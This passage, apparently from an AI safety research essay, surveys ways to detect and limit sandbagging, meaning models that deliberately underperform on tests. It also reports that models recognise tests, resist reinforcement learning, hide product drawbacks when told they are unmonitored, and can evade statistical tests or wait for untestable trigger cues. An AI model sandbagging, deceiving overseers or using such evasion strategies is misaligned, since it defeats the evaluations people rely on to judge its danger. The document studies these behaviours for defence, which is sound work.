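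- With a threshold of 500, a typical total before the last four tasks is about 110. Those tasks can add at most 360, so the agent can make a full effort on all four. It will probably score 70 or 90 on most of them, while an incompetent agent scores that high only 2 per cent of the time.
- With a threshold of 200, the agent can safely make a full effort on the last task in only about half of all runs.
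- With a threshold of 100, it can do so only if it scored zero on all of the first 49 tasks, which happens in about 8 per cent of runs. In the other 92 per cent it behaves exactly like an incompetent agent, so the test has nothing to detect.

### Why stricter thresholds encourage better hiding

Lowering the threshold allows fewer dangerous responses during the test, but also gives a strategic agent a stronger reason to imitate a harmless one. A low threshold also stops many honest agents, and at 100, more than half of the truly incompetent agents fail. A threshold of 500 produces much clearer evidence of sandbagging, but lets an agent collect up to 490 points from dangerous responses before the tester intervenes. That may be acceptable in a closed environment, but not if a response can affect the outside world.

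Safe exploration involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, the true margin at condition x was 6 − x, so an honest model gets no access beyond condition 6. If a cautious tester requires a margin of at least 2, that limit drops to 4. A model that wants more access then has a reason to exaggerate its margin between conditions 4 and 6, where an honest report would previously have been enough.

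Dyer and colleagues suggest separating the real threshold from the one the agent believes in. If the agent thinks the threshold is lenient, or that it will have little freedom after the test, it will hide less carefully, and the tester can still apply a strict threshold. This may be difficult with real models, which may already know from their training data how developers respond to high scores. A tester who uses this method repeatedly would also have to keep reports of it out of later models' training data.

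Shortening the free period is more reliable than pretending to shorten it, but the period would have to become very short. If close supervision after release cut it from 100 rounds to 10, passing would still be worth 784 points, more than the 490 an agent could collect during a test with a threshold of 500.

### If the agent knows about the statistical test

The likelihood-ratio test works only if the agent's scores are distributed differently from those of an incompetent agent. An agent that knows about the test can make the two distributions identical by always using the weakest arm, and then no analysis of the scores can tell the agents apart.

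An agent loses few points by using this disguise. With a threshold of 500, the weakest arm earns about 120 points during the test, and no agent that passes can earn more than 490. Perfect imitation therefore loses at most 370 points, less than 5 per cent of the 7,840 points from a free period of 100 rounds. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that advanced agents may recognise the danger of detection and sandbag in more sophisticated ways. An agent that can calculate the optimal strategy for a test can probably also foresee that someone might look for signs of that strategy.

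The trace also depends on the agent valuing points during the test, which is plausible for a model that wants to be helpful in every conversation. But Chen and colleagues consider an AI that cares only about what happens in real use. Such an AI gains nothing from a dangerous response in a test it recognises, so it has no reason to make a full effort even when this is safe. The likelihood-ratio test could then fail at every threshold.

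Some real models may be easier to catch because they sandbag clumsily, as Llama 3 8B did when it favoured certain answer positions. A tester could notice this pattern without modelling the system's aims, but can't assume that more capable models will make the same mistake.

### What honest incompetence looks like

Dyer and colleagues represent an incompetent agent by the weakest arm of the sandbagging agent. This makes the comparison simple, but a real model's weakness is likely to be less uniform. Suppose an honest model does badly on most tasks but happens to know the subject of the last four. With a threshold of 500, its scores would rise at the end just as a sandbagging agent's do. Because the test allows only two explanations, uniform weakness or sandbagging, it would probably misclassify this model as sandbagging.

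A tester can replace the assumed weakest arm with data from a real model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors could compare each suspect model with a weaker one they knew was benign. This comparison shows how one genuinely weak model performs, but other weak models may fail on different tasks, and a capable model could learn to imitate the weaker one.

The other probability in the likelihood ratio, that of the scores under sandbagging, is harder to calculate because the tester needs the score distribution of every arm the agent might use, including its favourite. Experimenters choose these distributions in a simulation, but with a real model the tester would already have to know how dangerous the model is at full effort, which is what the test is meant to measure.

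## What tests of behaviour can establish, and what reading internals adds

A tester often has no model of the system's aims and no record of what it does at full effort, and can only count what happens in tests. If the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, the tester can use ordinary statistics to work out how strong the evidence from a run of tests without failures is. That evidence can be almost worthless if the system reacts to something common in real use but rare in tests.

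### Showing that a capability is absent

A single failure proves little, but a long series of failures is evidence that a model rarely succeeds. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a statistical test. The tester chooses a threshold, such as a 1 per cent success rate, runs independent trials, and checks whether the successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold.

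The simplest rule passes a model only if it never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of p fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To limit false reassurance to 5 per cent, the tester needs enough trials to bring this probability below 0.05 when p is at the threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the numbers.

| Threshold | Trials needed, all without a success |
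|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. Kaur concludes that such suites are good enough for common kinds of harm but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The rule also fails many acceptable models. A model that succeeds in 0.1 per cent of attempts is well below the 1 per cent threshold, but it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one success in 299 trials. If the tester allows one success, the test needs 473 trials, and this model then passes 92 per cent of the time.

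Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators weigh the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average. Testing several capabilities at once requires more evidence for each. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 per cent, the simplest correction raises the number of trials per capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

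### One decision behind many trials

These numbers assume that the trials are independent. Test suites often contain many versions of the same question, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. In one of Kaur's examples, the questions come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, so 299 questions provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

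A model that decides once whether to hold back undermines the test far more, because that decision affects every trial. Suppose one in five dangerous models would hold back throughout the test. The chance that a dangerous model passes 299 trials is then 24 per cent instead of 5, and more trials cannot bring it below 20 per cent. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information, arguing that if one strategic policy produces all the answers, all the tests together cannot reveal more than that policy does.

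Testers can check their methods on a reference model that they know has the capability, but if that model does its best, the check will not reveal how well the methods work on models that hold back. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. But if half of the dangerous models would hold back successfully, the campaign would expose only 45 per cent of dangerous models, and a failure would divide the odds by only about 1.6.

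The UK AI Security Institute considers a weak system's failure on tests a good argument that the system is safe, provided there is also evidence against sandbagging and poor elicitation. It says confidence in this argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold. SafeOpt and similar methods move towards that threshold by design, so the argument is weakest for their final results.

### A trigger that is rare in tests

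Kaur points out that even a clean test record puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use, unless the tester can assume something that links the two settings. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting error can be in black-box testing, where the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

Srivastava considers a model with a hidden trigger, some property of the input that makes the model behave unsafely. Without the trigger, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The trigger is rare in tests and common in use. A self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region fits this definition, even though no deception is involved. For a model that recognises tests, the trigger could be anything that indicates real use.

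The tester draws m tests at random from a fixed source to estimate the model's average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof compares a safe model with one that has the trigger.

1. Unless a test happens to contain the trigger, both models give the same answers.
2. If each test contains the trigger with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^m.
3. The tester then has to give the same estimate for both models. Their true risks differ by q·G, where q is the trigger's rate in use and G is the extra loss it causes. An estimate close to one of the true values is far from the other.

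For at least one of the two models, the expected error is therefore no less than

(q·G/4)·(1 − p)^m.

With 1,000 tests, a trigger chance of 1 in 10,000 per test, and q and G both equal to 1, this comes to 0.226. The limit can be tightened if the true risks are 0 and 1, because the distances from any estimate to those two values add up to at least 1. The 4 in the formula can then be a 2, which raises the limit to 0.452. A tester who ran no tests and always answered 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5, so the 1,000 tests help very little.

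More tests help if the trigger sometimes occurs in them. On average, the trigger first occurs after 10,000 tests, and detecting it with 95 per cent probability takes about 30,000. If the trigger never occurs in tests, p is zero and running more of them doesn't change the limit. This is true of the model that adds 3 to its margin in every test, because its trigger is real use.

### When the tester can choose any input

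A tester does not have to draw tests from a fixed source. For one who can choose each input freely after seeing the earlier answers, Srivastava proves a different limit:

(p·G/4)·(1 − m·p).

In the same example this is only about 0.00002, a ten-thousandth of the first figure. Citing the paper's large number as a limit on all black-box testing would be a mistake.

The second limit is so small because the proof defeats a clever search by scattering the trigger at random over all possible inputs. Any input the tester picks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, but inputs in real use then have the same chance on average. The model therefore does harm in one use out of 10,000, and a tester who reports a risk of zero is almost right. This may still matter if the harm is irreparable, since a million uses would cause about 100 such cases.

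However, a low limit on the error does not guarantee that testing works when the tester can choose any input. The proof places the trigger without regard to what real use looks like. Suppose instead that every real conversation contains the same secret 40-character password, and that the model is harmful only when the password is present. No feasible number of guesses would find the password, yet the model would be harmful in every real conversation. The tester would fail only because they don't know what real conversations contain, and a copy of one would give them the password.

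Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) found a similar contrast in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. A system with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion possible input combinations. By their argument, even 130 million freely chosen tests cannot reliably distinguish a system of this size that never fails from one that fails on 2,001 combinations. Those failures make up only about one combination in 550 million, so they matter only if real use favours them or a single failure would be catastrophic.

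Estimating the average risk is much easier if the tester knows the conditions of use and can include them in the tests. The number of tests needed then depends on how much more common some inputs are in use than in testing. If no input is more than four times as common in use as in testing, running roughly four times as many tests is enough to make up for the mismatch. The trigger in Srivastava's example is 10,000 times as common in use as in testing, but a tester who knew the conditions of use could include it more often.

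Wu and colleagues assume a fixed model that responds to a given input the same way wherever it comes from. A model that holds back during tests can also satisfy this assumption, if everything it knows about its situation counts as part of the input. The value of a test therefore depends on whether the tester can reproduce the inputs of real use, matching them in every detail that could reveal a test.

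### How much the details give away

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) relates the cues a model can use to recognise a test to how much its behaviour could differ outside the test. If a model can use such cues, good behaviour in tests is compatible with many different dispositions. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

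More encouragingly, limiting the cues a model has about whether it is in a test also limits how much its behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the information these cues give, on a scale from 0 (none) to 0.69 (certainty). The probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2·I), so if the cues reveal nothing, the behaviour cannot differ. To guarantee a difference below 10 percentage points with this bound, the tester has to keep I below 0.005.

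This is a strict requirement for current models. If we again assume bell curves of the same width and no other clues, Claude Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.89 means the probability of an action could differ by up to 61 percentage points. Limiting the difference to 1 point would require an AUROC of about 0.507, which is barely better than guessing. Even a 1-point difference may be far too large for a catastrophic action.

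### A cue that no tester can produce

Srivastava's most pessimistic result concerns a tester who can choose any input but cannot produce the trigger. Each input has two parts, x and y, and the model becomes unsafe if f(y) = x. The function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert without a secret key. The deployment environment has the key and attaches a matching y to every x, so the trigger is always present in real use. A tester without the key has almost no chance of finding a matching pair, so no practical amount of testing can distinguish this model from a safe one.

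The result also requires f itself to be kept secret, so that the tester cannot compute it in the forward direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any y, calculate x = f(y) and submit the pair, and Srivastava acknowledges that the result would then fail.

The forum post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* discusses an older example by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that does not have this weakness. The model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A tester could understand this model completely and still be unable to make it misbehave. The post calls the example contrived, but argues that the real world contains many things nobody can predict or simulate, and that a model could use any of them to recognise that it is no longer in a test.

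The argument is more plausible for some kinds of use than others. A cue has to be common in real use as well as impossible to produce in a test to be dangerous, and users don't send the factors of RSA-2048. In a short conversation, almost everything in the model's input is text that a tester can copy from real conversations. Long tasks with real accounts are harder to imitate because the tester has to simulate how the world responds to the model's actions. A cue can also be dangerous without being mathematically impossible to fake, if faking it takes more resources than the tester has.

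It is less clear how a model would acquire such a trigger. Someone could plant one deliberately. Ordinary training gives a model no direct practice in reacting to a cue that never occurs there, though a model with aims of its own might work out that it should wait for convincing evidence that it is in real use. The drawback for such a model is that it has to behave well until the evidence arrives. The experiments on test recognition mostly point to cruder cues, which testers can remove.

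The cryptographic result shows that behavioural tests alone cannot provide a guarantee that covers every possible model. It does not show how likely a given model is to be of the kind it describes.

### Estimating the risk with a probe

A tester who can't produce the cue might examine the model's internals instead. One commenter on the forum post suggested altering them so that the model treats the cue as present. Another replied that the rule could be so scrambled inside the model that this would be extremely hard. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), some backdoors stay hidden even from someone with a complete description of the model, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

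For triggers that do leave a trace, Srivastava analyses a probe that reports whether the trigger is active. The quality of the probe is its rate of correct alarms plus its rate of correct all-clears, minus 1. A probe that is right 70 per cent of the time in both cases has a quality of 0.4, and a coin toss has a quality of zero. Srivastava's theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the risk in use:

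18·ln(12/η)/(γ²·e²).

Here γ is the quality of the probe, e is the error that the tester accepts and η is the probability of a larger error. With γ = 0.4, e = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 samples each from real use and from tests. With γ = 0.1, it gives 16 times as many, or nearly a million of each. The formula does not depend on how rare the trigger is in tests.

The proof has a gap, though, because it corrects the average losses for the probe's mistakes with a formula that works only in special cases. Suppose the trigger is active in 10 per cent of uses, the loss is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, and the probe has a quality of 0.4, as above. The true risk is then 0.1. Even with unlimited samples from real use, Srivastava's estimate would settle at about −0.03, which misses the true risk by more than the accepted error of 0.1.

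The part of the method that estimates how often the trigger is active is sound. It is useful when the tester already knows how much harm the trigger does but cannot see the harm in each case. A tester who can see the loss in each real use doesn't need a probe and can average the losses instead. The table compares the sample sizes needed for the same error and failure probability, and its second row assumes a known loss of 1.

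| Method | Probe quality 0.4 | Probe quality 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava's formula | About 62,000 | About 990,000 |
| Probe alone, with known losses | About 1,150 | About 18,400 |
| Averaging visible losses, no probe | 185 | 185 |

All the figures for probes assume that the tester knows exactly how often the probe is wrong. Suppose it raises false alarms in 34 per cent of harmless cases, but the tester believes the figure is 30 per cent. If the trigger is never active, the probe still raises an alarm in 34 per cent of cases, and the tester concludes that the trigger is active in 10 per cent of them. The 4-point error becomes 10 points because the calculation divides it by the probe's quality, which is 0.4 here. At a quality of 0.1, it would become 40 points. More samples do not reduce this error.

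To measure a probe's error rates, testers need cases where they know whether the trigger was active. Researchers can create such cases with a specially trained model, as Donnelly and colleagues did, but the probe may work differently on a model whose trigger arose in another way. Their best median AUROC was 0.72, which corresponds to a quality of about 0.32 if the scores are bell-shaped.

All the methods in the table also need samples from real use, which a tester deciding whether a model is safe to release does not yet have. A limited release at a low level of access can provide some, but they only show how the model behaves at that level. Before granting the next level, the tester still has to assume something, such as a Lipschitz constant for the true margin.

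## Ways to limit how far test results can mislead

A tester who cannot yet observe real use can still draw conclusions about it by assuming a limit on the gap between the shown margin and the true one. Suppose the shown margin, g(x), is never more than D above the true margin. The true margin is then at least g(x) − D, so the safety argument holds again if the tester subtracts D from every shown margin.

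With LoSBO, the method that relies on the Lipschitz constant alone, the tester certifies a point at a distance d from a tested condition if

y − E − D − L·d ≥ 0.

Here y is the reading and E is the limit on the measurement error. D has to hold at the conditions the tester tests. It also has to hold at the untested conditions if L limits only the slope of the shown margin and not that of the true margin. Because LoSBO allows for deliberate errors, the rule also covers a strategic model whose gap stays within D.

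In the worked example, the model shows a margin of 9 − x, while the true margin is 6 − x. The tester starts at condition 1 and uses a Lipschitz constant of 2.

| D | Certified after one test | Certified after two tests | Exploration approaches | True margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 8 | −2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Exploration ends at 9 − D. If D is set to the correct value of 3, exploration stops at the true boundary. For each unit above 3, the tester loses a unit of access that would have been safe, and at 8 the tester can't leave the seed. If D is set to 1, the tester certifies conditions past the boundary on the second test.

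It is hard to find evidence for a particular D, because D has to be an upper limit on the gap and most methods for exposing sandbagging give a lower limit. If a technique raises a model's score by 20 points, the gap was probably at least 20 points, but more ability may still be hidden.

### When elicitation limits the risk

The most direct way to get an upper limit on a model's capability is to train it until it does its best, then treat that score as the most it could achieve in real use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out three conditions for this argument. A model that would sandbag (deliberately underperform) in the final test must also sandbag on the training tasks, the training must penalise the sandbagging, and the training must actually remove it.

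There is good reason to expect training to remove sandbagging. A sandbagging model has to take an extra step, such as reasoning that it is being evaluated and should fail. If skipping that step improves the model's training results, a few examples may be enough to remove it. Ordinary training is also likely to remove sandbagging that affects many tasks, while a model that underperforms on only a few may have suspiciously low results on them.

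The essay also describes several ways in which the argument can fail.

- There may be too few tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may be sandbagging on only one of the other five.
- The examples may be worse than the model. Human demonstrations can't bring out an ability that humans lack, and a model may work best in ways no human would choose.
- Rare sandbagging has little effect on the average training result, so training may leave it in place.
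- A model may notice that it didn't write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them during training and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own answers.

Redwood Research accepts that elicitation need not be perfect if the developer allows a safety margin for what it misses. Developers can estimate this margin by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it their methods recover. But they can only check for abilities they have already seen, and a model that sandbags without having been trained to may respond differently from one trained to fail.

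### The auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which reports the results of a contest built on this idea. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

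The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. The table gives the team's overall estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a much smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
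| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only, with a habit of double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless model with the same habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless model that sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

To be right under the rules, the blue team had to give at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for a harmless model. It got only Oak right in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. After the first phase it wrote that it was confident Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Its correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake, because it was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning results, which were honest. The blue team's percentages may be somewhat exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confident answers.

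Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent as suspiciously close to half. The blue team suspected Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, but Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because the red team had trained it to reproduce the smaller model's probabilities for each word.

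Prompting misled the blue team further. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Cedar improved less than Yew, and the harmless models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use the reference model to judge what a normal improvement looked like.

Probes for deception did better, giving high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and they didn't work on Oak. The blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the warning about Cedar.

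The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The harmless models in that game had no distracting habits, and the sandbagger the team caught had learned from examples in which a model was told to fail, so some of its mistakes were obviously intentional.

### Training on a single example

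The most effective method was to train a model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the same test. The blue team repeated this training many times and kept the version with the highest score. This always raised Cedar above the level it reached when given its password.

The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed Oak. The password raised the same score by only 13 points, so a tester relying on the 35-point rise would have overestimated how much Oak had been hiding.

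The method also raised the scores of harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the transcript showed a winning series of moves.

Training can raise a model's score even when the model was not sandbagging. These improvements are false alarms for a blue team that has to identify the sandbaggers, but they do much less harm when a tester wants to know how dangerous a model could be. The tester can use the higher score without deciding whether the model was hiding its ability, was poorly elicited or had just learned something. If the training taught the model something new, the tester will be too cautious and restrict the model's access more than necessary, but this will not cause an accident.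 The researchers reach a similar conclusion and recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing possible sandbagging rather than detecting it.

However, the example must come from the right task. Cedar sandbagged across tasks, so training it on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score. Teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had exposed sandbagging in earlier studies, didn't help with either model and lowered most scores.

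Two sandbagging models are also far too few to support a value of D. Even if future sandbaggers were random draws from the same population as Cedar and Oak, two successes in two attempts would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a method that fails on up to 78 per cent of that population. The researchers give no error rates for this reason. They also warn that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag to protect their own goals.

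The gap may also depend on the condition, which makes safe exploration harder. Elicitation at the seed would have changed nothing for the model that held back only near the threshold, and the tester might have concluded that D was zero. The tester therefore has to repeat the elicitation at each newly certified condition, with examples of the tasks that matter there. For the most dangerous tasks, there may be no good example to train on.

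### Models that resist training

Developers who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. But this gives the model some control over the result. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above the average. If the model deliberately fails every time, all the attempts score the same, so training has nothing to strengthen.

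Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether a model can keep underperforming during reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code when it saw a sign of a safety test. Its code passed about 65 per cent of test cases without the sign and about 20 per cent with it. Reinforcement learning left the lower figure almost unchanged in versions strongly trained to underperform, but versions with less of that training recovered much of their performance. Models that were only prompted to underperform recovered within about 150 training steps.

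Training on correct examples worked even on the strongly trained versions. After about 100 steps, they performed as well with the sign as without it, even though the examples came from a smaller model. This is encouraging for testers who can't write perfect solutions, but the smaller model's solutions were good enough to pass a filter, and no such examples exist for tasks that only the tested model can do.

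Jang and colleagues also gave leading models varying amounts of information about their own training. Some models reasoned explicitly about suppressing their attempts, and did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in the prompt. The models mostly lacked the tendency to act on such plans, but a tester can't assume that later models will lack it too.

A human supervisor can counter the simplest kind of resistance by suggesting an approach the model has avoided and checking that the model makes a serious attempt at it. Redwood Research considers this promising, but the supervisor must be able to think of the approach and recognise a serious attempt.

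Successful training can also mislead researchers about why it worked. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes techniques that restored the performance of models whose prompts told them to sandbag. The techniques worked by making the models worse at following system prompts in general, without teaching them any aversion to sandbagging, so they might not work on a model that sandbags without being told to.

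### Adding noise to the weights

A tester can add random noise to a model's weights instead of training it. Tice and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 and used it to restore Mistral Large's full performance. Noise normally makes a model perform worse. But if the model is sandbagging, a small amount of noise may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before it damages the underlying skill, so the score rises. The method needs no examples of good performance.

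Later results are weaker. After the auditing game, its researchers tried noise on Cedar and Oak and divided the best score with noise by the score without it. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. In models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. Noise therefore exposes prompted sandbagging much better than trained sandbagging, and it can also raise scores when a model is not sandbagging.

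Jang and colleagues had more success. Moderate noise temporarily improved their model's code when the sign of a safety test was present, and only made it worse when the sign was absent. However, they added the noise to a small set of extra weights that had been trained to make the model underperform. A tester of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where to find such weights, or whether they were separate from the rest of the model.

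A model might also notice the interference. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, asked models whether anything had disturbed their processing of a sentence. Without any disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. With the strongest noise, most said yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time, though three of the models did less well. The noise was in the activations, so the result may not carry over to noise in the weights. If it does, noise strong enough to disrupt sandbagging could also let a model recognise the test.

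Even a reliable version would give only a lower limit on the gap, because the noise also reduces the model's skill by an unknown amount.

### Steering a model towards real use

If a model holds back because it recognises a test, the tester can try to remove that recognition by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs. Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering the model towards deployment reduced the annotations.

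Donnelly and colleagues used one of Hua's directions to steer their own model, which puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test. They compared steering with telling the model in the prompt that this was not an evaluation. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Prompts | No intervention | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
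| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign on real conversations, where it was already rare, but barely reduced it on the most recognisable test, where a tester would most need it reduced.

Nguyen and colleagues had earlier measured how much hidden ability steering recovers. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6 per cent of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly when it tried, and 15.6 per cent when told to sandbag. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5 per cent of this 43-point difference. Steering with features from a separate analysis of the model recovered at most 25 per cent, and a feature for Japanese emoticons did almost as well as the best of them. Ending the prompt with a sentence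 suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83 per cent. That still left about 7 points missing, so even with the best of these methods, D would have to be at least 7 points for this model.

Stronger steering is not an easy solution. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty answers when steered at some strengths and layers. Steering away from test recognition also didn't consistently reduce the models' remarks about tests, though they made few such remarks to begin with.

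A result in which nothing changes is also hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness didn't increase the self-preservation scores of either model the researchers steered. Strengthening awareness in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, lowered its score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, so awareness can make that model look safer. Suppressing awareness may have failed to raise the score because the model wasn't aware of the test to begin with, or because the steering didn't suppress its awareness.

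### Making a claim believable

Plain statements in the prompt worked better than steering in both experiments, but the models had little reason to doubt those statements. A model with something to hide might regard such a statement as part of the test. Haroen and colleagues therefore trained models on invented documents that supported the prompt's claim that nobody was monitoring the conversation. They had used the same method to support the note that led Kimi K2.6 to sandbag.

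In one test, Kimi played a sales assistant with a hidden goal of selling as many subscriptions as possible. When told that monitoring was off, it hid the product's drawbacks from customers in 11 per cent of runs before training on the documents and 90 per cent afterwards. Across the successful experiments, the training widened the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour by 24 to 68 percentage points.

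This method doesn't require the model to mistake the test for real use, so it may keep working as models get better at recognising tests. But the training can also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. In one set of programming tasks, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3 to 32 per cent. Haroen and colleagues treat their results as lower limits, because a model may still not fully believe the claim. Finding a small difference therefore doesn't confirm that a small D is right, although a large difference would rule it out.

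### Measurements the model does not control

All these methods try to make the model reveal its true margin. A tester can instead ask how much damage the model's access would allow, whatever the model did. If an AI agent can spend money only through a prepaid card with £500 on it, it can't spend more than £500, however skilled or hostile it is. The tester can check the limit with the bank without observing how the agent uses the card.

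Let w(x) be the worst-case margin, the distance between the danger threshold and the greatest damage that the access at condition x allows. The true margin can't be lower than w(x). Since w depends on the card, the network and the permissions, and not on the model's choices, measuring it doesn't change it. The original guarantee therefore holds for w, and so for the true margin, even if the model is strategic and remembers every test.

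If w(x) is 4 − x in the worked example, exploration stops at 4, as it did with a D of 5, but the tester no longer needs to estimate the gap. However, a harmless model then gets no more access than a dangerous one.

This works only if the limits are actually in place. A simple program that tries to connect to an outside address would have revealed the open internet connection behind Anthropic's July incidents. Unlike an AI system, which may recognise the test and hold back, such a program would try to connect whenever it was run.

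It is harder to show that a capable model can't break through a limit, because this depends on its hacking skill, which it might be hiding. To get round this, Redwood Research describes a method in which the developer replaces the untrusted model with an attacker at least as dangerous. For a locked-down computer system, this could be a team of security experts. If the model might be better than the experts at breaking out, their failure doesn't show that the limit will hold, and w becomes as uncertain as the model's skill.

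Outside records, such as bank statements and network logs, are a weaker safeguard than limits on the model's access. If the model can't alter these records, testers can see what it did even when it reports something else, so false reports no longer distort the results. But the model still chooses what to do. A model that can't attack and one that is waiting to attack would both produce a log with no attacks, so the log shows how the model behaved but not what it is able to do.

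Records from real use show how the system behaves outside tests, but they are available only after the behaviour has happened and may miss harm that nobody recognises at the time. One example Redwood Research gives of a risk measure is the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. A complete record of the code would contain every backdoor, but someone would still have to find them.

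Testers also can't use access limits to measure dangers that come from the content of an answer. A developer can limit how many questions a model answers, but a single reply might contain the missing step for a biological weapon. The same applies to persuasion and hacking advice, where another person does the damage using their own access. In these cases the worst-case margin is negative as soon as anyone can read the model's answers, unless the tester has other evidence about what the model knows.

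Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit access to the model, so the argument for safety has to rest mostly on elicitation. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to find out whether a malicious user could make it exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. Such an experiment can show what one well-equipped team achieved with the training methods of the time, but people who have the weights can keep trying as methods improve.
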